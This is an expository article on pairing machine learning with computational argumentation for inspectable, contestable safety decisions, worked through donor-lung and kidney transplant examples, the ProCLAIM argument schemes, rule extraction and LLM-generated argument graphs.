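# Combining machine learning with explicit argumentation for auditable safety decisions

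## Why pair arguments with learned evidence

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program stores the reasons for and against a claim as separate items, records which of them conflict, and uses that record to work out which claims to accept. A machine learning program instead finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Researchers have combined the two since the early 2000s, some of them for decisions where a mistake can injure or kill and where someone must be able to check afterwards how the decision was made.

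### A smoker's lung

One such decision is whether to transplant a lung from a donor who smoked but had no chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the lasting obstruction of the airways that smoking often causes. Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues chose this case for their 2007 paper, *Agents Deliberating Over Action Proposals Using the ProCLAIM Model*, because doctors disagreed about it. Medical guidelines treated a history of smoking as sufficient reason to discard the lung, but some qualified physicians considered it usable if the donor didn't have COPD. Either mistake can be fatal, since a bad lung may fail in the recipient and discarding a good one leaves a patient on the waiting list. At the time, doctors at the donor's hospital decided alone, so a lung could be discarded even when the recipient's surgeons had good grounds for wanting it.

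Medical opinion has changed since then. The strict criteria date from around the 1990s and ruled out smokers altogether, according to Vanluyten, Novysedlak and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting extended-criteria donors in lung transplantation*. In American registry data, the share of lung donors who met the standard criteria fell from 34% in 2005 to 14% in 2018. Recipients of lungs from donors who smoked less than 20 pack-years (one pack-year is a packet a day for a year) do about as well in the long run as recipients of non-smokers' lungs. Above that level, the findings differ. *Short- and Long-Term Impact of Smoking Donors in Lung Transplantation* compared 293 transplants and found that recovery after surgery took longer as pack-years rose, but overall survival did not differ. Only 23 of those recipients had lungs from the heaviest smokers, too few to rule out a modest harm. A surgeon quoted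 in Cleveland Clinic's *donor smoking or substance use alone should not deter acceptance* considers the loss of lung function minimal and the waiting list the greater danger. The data behind that opinion left out lungs that doctors had already rejected, so they are weak evidence about smokers' lungs in general.

Three kinds of system could assess the offer. The first, a rule-based system, checks the donor against a list. *Etiologic characteristics revealed by mNGS-mediated ultra-early and early microbiological identification* reproduces the list of one Chinese hospital, which excluded donors over 60, donors with chest trauma and donors whose smoking history exceeded a threshold of 20. Under the 1990s criteria, the system would reject the lung. Under the Chinese list, its answer can depend on whether the donor's smoking figure is 19 or 21. Anyone can see how the system reached its answer,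 but neither list has an entry for COPD, so the system can't take into account the specialist's reason for accepting the lung.

A classifier trained on CT scans can detect lung damage that no smoking threshold captures. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* reports that Ram and colleagues trained one on scans of 100 pairs of donor lungs, and that it classified suitability correctly 85% of the time. But the classifier outputs only a label or a score, and a surgeon cannot tell from that alone whether it reflects diseased tissue, an old scar or a quirk of the scanner.

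A hybrid system lays the dispute out as *arguments*, each of which is a claim and the reasons offered for it, treated as one unit. Arguments A to C below come from Tolchinsky and colleagues. D and E illustrate what a trained model and a file of past cases could add.

| Argument | Claim and reason | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Transplant this lung, because a lung and a possible recipient are available | The proposal being judged |
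| B | The graft will fail, because the donor smoked and the recipient will reject the lung | Attacks A |
| C | Smoking will not have that effect here, because the donor had no COPD | Attacks B |
| D | The donor did have COPD, because a classifier found emphysema (a form of it) on the CT scan | Attacks C |
| E | The lung is likely to work, because lungs from similar donors worked in the past | Supports A |

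An *attack* counts against another argument and a *support* counts in its favour. C does not support A, because it only removes an objection and gives no reason to transplant. People seem to make this distinction too. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* cites user studies in which participants treated support differently from defence against an attacker. D rests on *learned evidence*, which a trained model produces, and E rests on *case-based evidence*, which comes from recorded past cases and their outcomes.

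The arguments and the relations between them form a graph called an *argumentation framework*. A fixed rule called a *semantics* computes from the graph which arguments to accept or how strong each one is. With only A, B and C, nothing rebuts C, so B is rejected and the proposal is accepted. Adding D defeats C and reinstates B, so the proposal is rejected unless someone can rebut the scan. If the semantics gives each argument a score, E may restore part of the proposal's score.

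### Inspection, contest and revision

A person must be able to inspect an auditable decision, contest it and have it revised. Inspecting it means seeing which reasons and evidence produced the verdict. Contesting it means objecting on stated grounds that the system has to take into account. If the objection succeeds, the revision may be local, affecting only this donor, or global, changing the shared arguments so that later donors also get a different answer.

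In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three targets of an objection. A surgeon might dispute the output (this lung is usable), the reasoning behind it (smoking does not lead to graft failure in a donor without COPD) or the whole model (the smoking criterion is wrong for every donor). The surgeon can dispute the output without an explanation, but needs to see the reasoning before disputing either the reasoning or the model. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, also gives people a legal right to contest certain automated decisions about them.

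Inspecting the reasons given for a decision is of little use if they played no part in it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible but entirely unfaithful. Suppose the CT classifier refuses a lung because of a scanner quirk, and a second program, used to explain the refusal, outputs that smoking raises the risk of graft failure. This is medically sensible and any transplant surgeon might accept it, but it had nothing to do with the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

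If users decide better with explanations than without them, that is also only weak evidence that the explanations show how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing about how the system works.

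### The case for the hybrid and the doubts about it

The general case for joining arguments to learned evidence has four premises:

1. Fixed rules are rigid and go out of date.
2. Trained models are opaque.
3. Explanations written after a decision may be unfaithful to it.
4. People already reason by weighing arguments for and against.

If all of these premises hold, it makes sense to draw evidence from trained models and case records, set it out as arguments, and reach the verdict by a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat, but each premise is open to doubt.

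The lung criteria support the complaint about rules. Tolchinsky and colleagues noted that the more advanced transplant units already departed from the agreed criteria, because research moved faster than the published lists. But people can rewrite rules, and a threshold of 20 is already looser than a ban on smokers. Rigid rules can also protect patients, since an ingenious argument for using a doubtful organ could lead to a patient's death. Argument systems need rules too. In ProCLAIM, the model that Tolchinsky and colleagues built for such deliberations, a program checks each argument against encoded guidelines, so an outdated guideline can still count against a good argument. The argument layer lets people introduce an exception without first rewriting the rule. They must still keep the stock of arguments current, and Rago lists acquiring this knowledge among the bottlenecks that argument-based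 methods have yet to overcome.

Opacity has done real damage. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a black-box model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded money back from families who had done nothing wrong. Adding a layer of arguments is not necessarily the remedy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using a model simple enough to read. Rudin argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 factors, but a model of three rules about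 age and past crimes matches its accuracy.

Transplant medicine already has simple models, such as the LUNDON score, which predicts from nine variables whether doctors will accept a donor's lungs. *The addition of computed tomography (CT) findings maintains the predictive performance* reports a C-statistic of 0.883 for the score, meaning that it ranks the accepted donor higher in about 88% of pairs of one accepted and one rejected donor. Adding CT findings raised the C-statistic only to 0.890. Three other scores did less well in *Association Between Three Lung Donor Scores and Lung Acceptance*, a Swiss study of 1,515 donors. They reached between 0.70 and 0.77 on the equivalent measure, and the researchers found all three limited as standalone models.

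All these figures measure agreement with what doctors did, and a score fitted to past acceptances can reproduce past caution about smokers. LUNDON also predicted whether the graft survived its first year, which is closer to what a patient needs to know. Rudin's alternative is therefore a serious rival for decisions that depend on a few measured variables. People can inspect a short score in full and revise it by changing a weight. It is weaker when its variables omit the decisive reason. Rudin points to this difficulty in COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A readable model would at least let the judge see the omission, while an argument graph would let the judge add the missing reason to the calculation. Only experiments can show whether adding it leads to better decisions.

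Rudin argues that if an explanation written afterwards matched a black-box model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads in the other 10% of cases. Even an explanation that matches every prediction may not show how the model reached them, because two models can make the same predictions from different variables. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, make this problem worse because they can write fluent reasons for anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that LLMs' explanations of their own answers favour plausibility over faithfulness, and that training on human ratings may be partly to blame.

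Defenders of the hybrid reply that the argument graph itself produces the decision, so an explanation read off the graph must be faithful. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, describe such explanations as faithful by definition. That is right for the last step, from graph to verdict, but not for the classifier that found emphysema in argument D, or for an LLM that wrote an argument and gave it a starting score. These can be as opaque inside a graph as outside one. Jacovi and Goldberg warn in general terms against taking a claim of built-in interpretability on trust. They also regard perfect faithfulness as practically unattainable and would rather measure it by degrees, but nobody has settled how to do this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an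 open problem.

The premise about human reasoning has the least support. Rago relies on the psychologists Mercier and Sperber, who hold that all human reasoning is argumentative, and reports a study in which people understood and trusted a film recommender more after it gave them argument-based explanations. Trusting a film recommender is very different from making a sound judgement about an organ, and higher trust is no benefit when the system is wrong. Rago says that the claimed advantages for users still need testing. In their survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) call the lack of user studies a crucial gap and mention doubts raised in other work about whether formal argumentation models everyday arguing well. There is better evidence for a concern about single recommendations. Yin and colleagues cite studies in which people who received one recommendation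 with an explanation either relied on it too much or dismissed it without much thought. This supports showing the reasons on both sides, though a plain list might do this as well as a graph.

### From expert systems to language models

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Such rules have exceptions, which classical logic handles badly because new facts can never overturn a conclusion. Researchers responded with nonmonotonic logics, in which they can. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) showed that many of these logics are special cases of a single theory. The theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on what they contain, and follows the principle that whoever has the last word wins. Rago and colleagues trace some of the earliest combinations of argumentation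 with machine learning to 2004, when Gómez and Chesñevar proposed using arguments to choose between groups when a neural network assigned one item to several. In 2015, Carstens and Toni used classifiers' outputs as starting scores for arguments and improved the classification of tweets and film reviews as positive or negative. Most of the datasets in this literature were small, and the arguments often came from hand-written knowledge or from rules extracted from tables by a program.

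LLMs loosened that constraint because they can draft arguments from ordinary text. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the LLM proposes arguments and relations, and a separate deterministic program computes the verdict. Argumentative LLMs and ArgRAG, two systems for checking factual claims, work this way. MArgE merges arguments from several LLMs to reduce the effect of any one model's fabrications, and ArgMed-Agents applies argument templates to clinical decisions. Yin and colleagues propose ranking the options instead of recommending one. In their invented pneumonia example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31, and the doctor has to break the tie. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes so far operate in constrained settings. They also cite experiments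 on preparing argumentative essays, in which LLMs handled the individual steps well but did worse when the steps ran in sequence, with each step passing its errors to the next.

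## Setting out what may be argued

Before anyone can weigh the arguments about an organ, someone has to decide which arguments the system will accept. Argument templates are a compromise between free text and a fixed list of reasons. If doctors can type whatever they like, a program can't easily work out which earlier argument a new one attacks, or whether it is relevant. But limiting them to ticking reasons on a fixed list turns the system back into a checklist.

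### Argument schemes and critical questions

An *argument scheme* is a template for a common kind of argument, with blanks to fill in. According to *Diagramming Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (2002), Arthur Hastings analysed many schemes in his 1963 doctoral thesis, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca identified many in *The New Rhetoric* (1969). An argument that follows a scheme makes its conclusion reasonable to accept for the time being, but doesn't prove it. The conclusion lapses if someone raises a good objection that nobody can answer. Each scheme therefore comes with *critical questions*, which are standard questions for challenging arguments of that kind.

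Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) explain in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* that setting out what may be argued is more necessary for decisions about what to do than for questions of fact. Suppose someone has to be in London at 4.15 and decides to catch the 2.30 train because it arrives by then. A listener can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because there may be another way to get there, or the journey may rule out something better or have bad side effects. The philosopher Douglas Walton's critical questions cover these three doubts and add a fourth, whether the action is possible.

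Atkinson and colleagues found the four questions too coarse, because "goal" can mean several things. In another of their examples, a person in Liverpool plans to take a train to London to see a friend who is about to leave for Australia. If the goal is to be in London, the alternative is to drive there. If it is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow airport. If it is to honour the friendship, a phone call and an apology might do. Their scheme therefore separates the present circumstances, the action, the circumstances it will produce, the goal these achieve and the value the goal serves. Because each part can be challenged, the four questions become sixteen. Four of the sixteen concern whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would work in them, both of which Walton had taken for granted in his list.

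A particular application may need only a few of these. *Argumentation for Decision Support* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2006) uses five in a program that chooses a drug to prevent blood clots (the medical details are only an illustration). The program proposes aspirin, and questions about alternatives bring up clopidogrel and streptokinase. Further questions raise an objection to each drug: aspirin could cause an ulcer because the patient has a history of gastritis, clopidogrel exceeds the budget, and streptokinase has only a 30% chance of working in a patient aged 72. Unlike a checklist, the program also applies the questions to the objections, and finds that the one about ulcers assumes the patient is taking nothing to reduce stomach acid. Adding an acid-reducing drug removes that objection and makes aspirin acceptable again.

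### ProCLAIM's mediator and its four resources

ProCLAIM applies schemes and critical questions to the narrower problem of whether an action will cause harm serious enough to rule it out. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* (Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues, 2012) sets out the model for different kinds of participants, who may be doctors or programs acting for them.

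The transplant application is older. *Using Arguing Agents to increase the Human Organ Pool for Transplantation* (Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, 2005) proposes a way to stop a single coordinator from discarding an organ before the units that might use it have a say. Doctors in Catalonia were then discarding 20% of kidneys, 60% of hearts, 85% of lungs and 95% of pancreases from the donors they identified, though these figures don't show how many of the organs a surgeon could have used safely. Under the proposal, the coordinator gives reasons for judging an organ usable or unusable, and every transplant unit with a suitable patient can reply. If even one unit has valid reasons for using the organ, nobody may discard it before offering it to that unit.

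A program called the mediator runs the exchange. It shows participants which replies they can make, decides whether to accept each argument they submit, and evaluates the accepted arguments to reach a verdict. It uses four resources.

| Resource | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme repository | Argument schemes and their critical questions | Lists the possible replies to each argument |
| Guidelines | The criteria that transplant organisations have agreed on | Shows whether an argument fits established medical knowledge |
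| Past cases | Earlier deliberations and what happened afterwards | Helps to set an argument's strength and can add arguments |
| Standing of participants | Their roles and track records | Raises or lowers an argument's strength |

Each scheme in the repository fixes the form of an argument, for instance that some fact about the donor will prevent a feared effect. The guidelines list which facts doctors already recognise as preventing such effects. The claim that a smoker's lung is safe because the donor had no COPD has the right form even if no guideline mentions it.

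The mediator can admit this argument despite its conflict with the guidelines. In the version that Tolchinsky and colleagues described in 2007, it sets an argument's strength from the guidelines, the past cases and the participant's standing together, and excludes only arguments that fall below a threshold. A good record with similar organs can therefore outweigh a conflict with the guidelines. If such a conflict were always enough to exclude an argument, the system would only repeat the criteria that the recipient's surgeons want to question. The choice of threshold is itself a safety decision, because a low one may admit a persuasive but dangerous argument and a high one may exclude any argument that conflicts with the guidelines.

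In the 2005 design, a transplant unit that calls an organ usable commits itself to accepting the organ and transplanting it successfully. Its reputation rises if it does so and falls if it doesn't, unless it can give a valid reason, such as a recipient who suddenly developed a fever. A long record of success with doubtful organs is evidence of skill, but it is weaker evidence about any one argument. A unit that does few transplants will also have little record, however good its arguments are.

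### One deliberation, move by move

Every argument in the 2007 version has five parts:

⟨context, fact, action, effect, negative goal⟩

The context contains the facts that everyone accepts, and the fact is whatever the new argument adds to them. The negative goal is the harm that would follow from the action. Arguments against the action end in a named harm, such as graft failure or severe infection, and arguments in favour end in *nil*, meaning that no harm will follow. ProCLAIM leaves out the value that Atkinson and colleagues had included in their scheme, because all participants are assumed to be pursuing the recipient's quality of life, so the cost of a transplant is not open to debate.

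Six schemes fill in this pattern in different ways.

| Scheme | What the argument claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AS1 | The action is appropriate | An organ and a possible recipient are available |
| AS2 | A further fact makes the action harmful | The donor smoked, so the graft will fail |
| AS3 | Another fact will stop the effect from happening | The donor had no COPD |
| AS4 | The effect will happen but will do no harm in this case | The donor had HIV, but so does the recipient |
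| AS5 | An additional action will prevent the effect | The recipient will take penicillin |
| AS6 | The fact or action just introduced is itself harmful | Two people with HIV can have different strains, so the recipient may get a second infection |

The critical questions connect the schemes. AS1 has one question, whether there is a contraindication (a medical reason against the action), and anyone who answers yes must use AS2. AS2 has three questions, which lead to AS3, AS4 and AS5. Participants can question whether any of those three replies brings a new danger, which leads to AS6. Each of the three also changes the agreed facts or the plan, so participants can use AS2 again. They can also ask an opponent to describe an effect or a harm more precisely.

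Given background knowledge Γ, no member of the set of new facts B may follow from the agreed context A, and B must not contradict A. These conditions keep participants from repeating or contradicting what everyone has already accepted.

The case of the infected donor in the 2007 and 2012 papers shows how the schemes work together. The donor died of *Streptococcus viridans* endocarditis, a bacterial infection of the heart, and the guidelines suggest discarding the kidney.

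1. **AS1.** A doctor proposes the transplant, since a kidney and a possible recipient are available.
2. **AS2.** The donor's infection is a contraindication, because it will pass to the recipient and cause a severe infection. This attacks move 1.
3. **AS5.** Penicillin will prevent the infection. This attacks move 2.
4. **AS2.** The recipient is allergic to penicillin and will go into anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. This attacks move 3.
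5. **AS5.** The recipient can take teicoplanin, a different antibiotic, instead. This attacks move 2.

The proposal stands after move 1, fails after move 2, recovers after move 3, fails again after move 4 and recovers after move 5. Move 4 uses AS2 rather than AS6 because the danger depends on a new fact about this patient, not on penicillin alone.

Move 5 targets move 2, offering a second, separate way to prevent the infection. It does not target the allergy in move 4, because AS5 only adds a treatment to the existing plan. If it did, the recipient would take both antibiotics and still have the allergic reaction. The allergy still defeats the plan to use penicillin, and the remaining plan is to transplant the kidney and give teicoplanin.

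Anyone can now question teicoplanin in the same way, and the deliberation ends when nobody has anything to add. The schemes guarantee that each reply addresses a particular step of the argument it attacks, but not that the medicine is right. If the proposal is accepted, that means only that it has survived the objections people raised.

### Arguing about facts that nobody knows yet

The moves so far rest on facts that the participants know, but some facts become available only after part of the decision has been carried out. ProCLAIM handles these with hypothetical arguments, which start from an assumption that may turn out to be false. In its example, surgeons can check how a pancreas looks only after retrieving it from the donor. Before then, a doctor can't assert that the pancreas looks diseased, but can argue that the transplant would be unsafe if it did.

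Treating the argument as hypothetical produces a conditional plan: retrieve the pancreas, inspect it, and transplant it only if it looks healthy. Leaving the argument out would hide a known risk, and treating it as true would mean discarding every pancreas without inspecting it. The timing matters because a Catalan unit that had accepted an organ could still refuse it during or after retrieval, but by then another unit was very unlikely to use it.

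The graph also shows which unknown facts are worth finding out. A program can compute the verdict once with an unknown fact set to true and once with it set to false. If the verdict changes, the decision depends on that fact. Suppose nobody knows whether the kidney recipient is allergic to penicillin. While penicillin is the only treatment proposed, the decision depends on the allergy. Once someone proposes teicoplanin, the decision no longer depends on it, provided the recipient can take teicoplanin.

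Checking one fact at a time can mislead, however. Suppose nobody knows whether the recipient is allergic to either antibiotic.

| Allergic to penicillin? | Allergic to teicoplanin? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Transplant |
| Yes | No | Transplant |
| No | Yes | Transplant |
| Yes | Yes | Do not transplant |

Having just one of the two allergies doesn't change the verdict for a recipient who otherwise has none, but having both does. To catch such cases, a program would have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* unknown facts. Ten unknown facts give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily check. The table doesn't show how likely each row is, so the doctors still have to judge whether a remote possibility justifies delaying for a test.

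### Building a repository for a new field

ProCLAIM's designers wrote their earliest transplant schemes in what Tolchinsky and colleagues called a somewhat ad hoc way, which made the model hard to apply elsewhere. They intended the six general schemes as a basis for building repositories more systematically. Someone starting in a new field can work through the critical questions in order:

1. Name the action and the minimum facts that justify proposing it, such as an available organ and a possible recipient.
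2. List the harms that would rule the action out. For transplants these include graft failure, severe infection and cancer.
3. Ask what kinds of fact could turn the action into one of those harms, and write a version of AS2 for each kind. One version might have a blank for the donor's disease and another for the condition it would cause in the recipient.
4. For each version, ask what could stop the effect, what could make it harmless and what treatment could prevent it. The answers become versions of AS3, AS4 and AS5.
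5. Ask what new danger each of these replies could bring. Write a version of AS6 if the reply is dangerous in itself, and return to step 3 if the danger depends on a further fact.

The guidelines then supply the recognised ways to fill in the blanks. Tolchinsky's doctoral thesis, *ProCLAIM* (2012), applied the model to industrial wastewater as well as to transplants. In the wastewater case, the action is a factory's discharge, and the participants argue about whether it is safe for the environment. Another thesis, *Management of industrial wastewater discharges in river basins through agents' argumentation*, also proposes prototypes for this kind of dispute. The wastewater application shows that the general schemes don't depend on anything specific to organs, though both fields have the advantage of written regulations to encode.

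Following these steps takes expert knowledge. A programmer may be able to write a blank for "treatment that prevents the effect", but is unlikely to know that teicoplanin belongs in it when a patient can't take penicillin. Two of the five people who wrote the 2005 paper worked at the Hospital de la Santa Creu i Sant Pau in Barcelona. *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021) provides schemes for treatment decisions, and a new specialty is likely to need the same work.

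Experts and programmers working together can still get the encoding wrong. Two of the nine formal arguments in the 2007 paper appear to contain mistakes. The reply about a recipient who already has HIV lists hepatitis C instead, and the argument about the penicillin allergy classifies anaphylaxis as a severe infection. A reader of the paper can see what was meant, but in a working system the first mistake could lead the mediator to accept a kidney from a donor with HIV for a recipient who had only hepatitis C.

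It is harder to choose how specific the schemes should be. A scheme with one blank for "any fact that makes the action harmful" covers everything, but it doesn't help the doctor fill in the blank and gives the program little to check. With a scheme for "a bacterial infection in the donor that will pass to the recipient", the doctor knows exactly what to enter, and the argument is easier to match with earlier deliberations. But a repository needs many more schemes if they are this narrow, and each missing one leaves a gap. The sensible course is to write specific schemes for common dangers and keep a general one for the rest, even though the program can check less of what people enter there.

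Someone also has to keep the knowledge current. Transplant organisations already revise and publish their criteria periodically, so they are the natural choice to maintain the guidelines. A new antibiotic would usually need only a new entry in the guidelines, because AS5 already has a place for preventive treatments. A new kind of reason needs a change to the repository, which takes people who understand both the medicine and the schemes. In the 2005 proposal, the units' own justifications were meant to help refine the criteria over time. That would spread the work, but somebody would still have to decide when a successful exception had become good general practice.

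### The hazard that no scheme mentions

Tolchinsky and colleagues describe the repository as encoding "all possible lines of reasoning that should be pursued" on an issue. No group of experts can be sure they have done this. Suppose the people who built a kidney repository considered diseases in the donor and the recipient, but not delays in transport. A doctor who learned that the kidney had spent too long in transit would find no suitable reply on the mediator's list.

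This omission is dangerous because ProCLAIM treats an action as appropriate until someone shows that it will do harm, so a hazard with no scheme cannot change the verdict from "transplant". A system that presumed every organ unsafe would instead waste organs whenever a reason in their favour had no scheme. The gap remains under either presumption, and Atkinson and colleagues regard the difficulty as inherent in programs that reason about action, because unforeseen consequences can arise at any time, while a designer has to fix in advance what the program can consider.

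Critical questions help to some extent. "Is there a contraindication?" is not tied to a particular list, so it might remind a doctor of the delayed flight. But the reminder is useful only if the doctor can enter the answer, which is another reason to keep a general version of AS2 in the repository. The question also works better for people than for programs, because a program acting for a hospital can answer it only from the knowledge its designers gave it.

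The mediator can also bring in an argument that mattered in a similar past case, even if nobody has raised it this time. Inviting several transplant units to reply increases the chance that one will notice a danger the others missed. However, past cases contain only hazards that somebody recognised and recorded, and doctors with the same training may share a blind spot. These measures therefore work best against hazards that are known but forgotten. A hazard that is new to everyone, or that the system can't express, needs a safeguard outside the argument graph. A doctor who sees such a danger must be able to stop the transplant immediately, and the designers can add the missing scheme afterwards.

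### What the researchers built

The transplant work became one of two large demonstrators in ASPIC, a European Union research project on argumentation that began in 2004. Seven universities and research laboratories and two companies took part over nearly four years. *Argumentation-Based Agents to Increase Human Organ Availability for Transplant* (Tolchinsky, Cortés and Grecu, 2007) describes the demonstrator, CARREL+, which was meant to help transplant doctors in different places deliberate over whether an organ was usable. It used ASPIC's general software components for drawing inferences and conducting dialogues. Researchers also built a prototype of ProCLAIM.

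These systems showed that software could support such an exchange, but nobody tested them on patients. There are therefore no results on how many more organs surgeons would have used, how many of those would have failed, or whether doctors could have finished arguing before an organ deteriorated.

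## Producing arguments with trained models

In ProCLAIM, the content of every argument comes from doctors or the people who programmed their software. Writing this content takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have looked for ways to get arguments from trained models instead. The four main ways differ in where the reasons come from and whether the system produces new ones for each case.

| Source of the arguments | When the system produces them | Main attraction | Main weakness |
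|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier's output | For each case | It can use scans and other data that nobody has put into words | The reason behind the output stays hidden |
| Rules extracted from past data | Once, in advance | Counts from past records back each rule | A rule may reflect a coincidence, or mean nothing to a doctor |
| An LLM writing about one case | For each case | It needs no preparation and can respond to unusual details | The LLM may invent or omit reasons |
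| An LLM reading policy documents | Once, in advance | Experts can review the arguments before anyone uses them | One mistake affects every case it applies to |

### A classifier's output as a premise

Argument D in the smoker's lung case was that the donor did have COPD, because a classifier had found emphysema on the CT scan. The classifier supplies only the finding of emphysema, so someone still has to infer COPD from it and recognise that COPD defeats the argument for using the lung.

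A designer could write a scheme for this in which the classifier reports a finding and is usually right about such findings, so the patient probably has the condition. The critical questions might include whether the scan was clear, whether the training data included scans from this type of machine and whether another test disagrees. A surgeon who knows that the scanner produces odd shadows could then attack D without understanding how the classifier works. This approach suits classifiers that researchers have already tested on similar patients, because the error rate shows how far to trust the premise. But the surgeon can't dispute the reasons behind the finding, because the graph doesn't contain them.

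The classifier's probability can also serve as the argument's *base score*, its score before the system takes other arguments into account, as in Carstens and Toni's work on tweets and film reviews. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with an LLM that extracts arguments from debates, using both the score the LLM gives when prompted and the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced. The classifier's and the LLM's scores both measure the model's confidence in its output. If a scanner fault causes the classifier to assign a high probability to a false premise, the graph will contain that premise with a high score.

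### Rules extracted from data

Rules are easier to inspect. In *A Novel Integration of Data-Driven Rule Generation and Computational Argumentation*, Rizzo, Verda and colleagues (2024) used the Logic Learning Machine (LLM, but unrelated to large language models), a program that finds if-then rules in tables of past cases. The program divides each numerical variable into ranges, encodes the ranges as zeros and ones, searches for combinations that separate one outcome from the other, and turns these into rules. Rizzo and colleagues limited each rule to four conditions.

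Each rule becomes an argument, and any two rules with opposite conclusions attack each other. The decision on a new case uses only the rules whose conditions the case meets. If these include rules on both sides, each one has an attacker. *Grounded semantics*, the most cautious way of deciding which arguments to accept, starts from unattacked arguments, so it accepts none of them.

Rizzo and colleagues get round this by discarding some of the attacks. They first give each rule a weight:

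weight = covering × (1 − error)

A rule's covering is the share of past cases with the predicted outcome that meet its conditions, and its error is the share of cases with the other outcome that meet them. For example, a rule that predicts heart failure might fit 50% of the patients who developed it and 10% of those who didn't, which gives it a weight of 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. If an opposing rule fits 30% of the patients without heart failure and 20% of those with it, its weight is 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24. The program discards the weaker rule's attack first, so the stronger rule wins. If it discards both attacks, it accepts both rules and the case is undecided.

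The number of attacks to discard therefore matters a lot. Rizzo and colleagues tried several settings on four public datasets, about car ratings, incomes, bank marketing and complications after heart attacks. On the car data, keeping half of the total attack weight left no case undecided. On the income data, some settings that used grounded semantics and discarded few attacks left 60% to 93% of cases undecided, which Rizzo and colleagues considered too many for practical use. They expect people to find an argument graph easier to follow than a list of rules, but didn't measure this.

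A second method, ArgEML, also learns the exceptions to its rules. In *Argumentation-based Explainable Machine Learning (ArgEML)*, Prentzas, Gavrielidou and colleagues applied it to 445 regions from images of the womb lining, 236 malignant and 209 benign. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 400 of the regions. They kept four of its rules, two for each diagnosis, which together covered almost every training case. A typical case met the conditions of two rules, which could support different diagnoses.

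One of the four rules classified a region as malignant if its contrast was at most 5.03 and its entropy (a measure of irregular texture) was above 1.30. It was wrong in 28% of the training cases it covered. Prentzas and colleagues looked for a pattern among the benign cases it covered, turned the pattern into a counterargument and gave it priority over the original rule. The error fell to 18%. They then added priorities to settle conflicts between the four main rules, some of which apply only under certain conditions.

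On the 45 regions held back for testing, the finished graph was right in 71% of cases and wrong in 18%. In the other 11% it supported both diagnoses and gave the arguments for each. A doctor may find such a result more useful than a forced guess, because it identifies the patients who need another test.

Some of the learned arguments are doubtful, however. One priority applies only when a measure of homogeneity lies between 0.454 and 0.46, a range so narrow that it may only reflect chance in the training data. A gynaecologist can read a rule about contrast and entropy but has no medical grounds for agreeing or disagreeing with it, even if the rule is reliable. Prentzas and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", which would make the rules easier to read but would not give them a medical justification. Extracted rules work better when they use variables, such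 as a patient's age or blood pressure, that already mean something to the people who will argue about them.

### Arguments written for one case

An LLM can write arguments in ordinary medical language without a table of past cases. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced the method known as ArgLLM, which judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

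1. One prompt asks the LLM for a short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. The LLM should return "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing argument to offer.
2. A further prompt asks how confident the LLM is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. The answer becomes the argument's base score. The claim itself receives either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the LLM.
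3. A fixed formula combines the scores. If the claim ends up above 0.5, ArgLLM classifies it as true.

The result is a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF), a graph with attacks, supports and a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument. The claim at the top is the *root argument*, and its score after the calculation is its *final strength*. The simplest graph has three arguments: the claim, one supporter and one attacker. A deeper version adds a supporter and an attacker for each of the last two, for a total of seven arguments.

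The LLM supported the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain with an argument, scored at 85%, that the works had been controversial. The attacking argument, scored at 70%, began with the lack of precise historical records. A lack of records is more a reason for doubt than evidence that the claim is false, but the graph has only one kind of attack and treats the argument as a reason against the claim.

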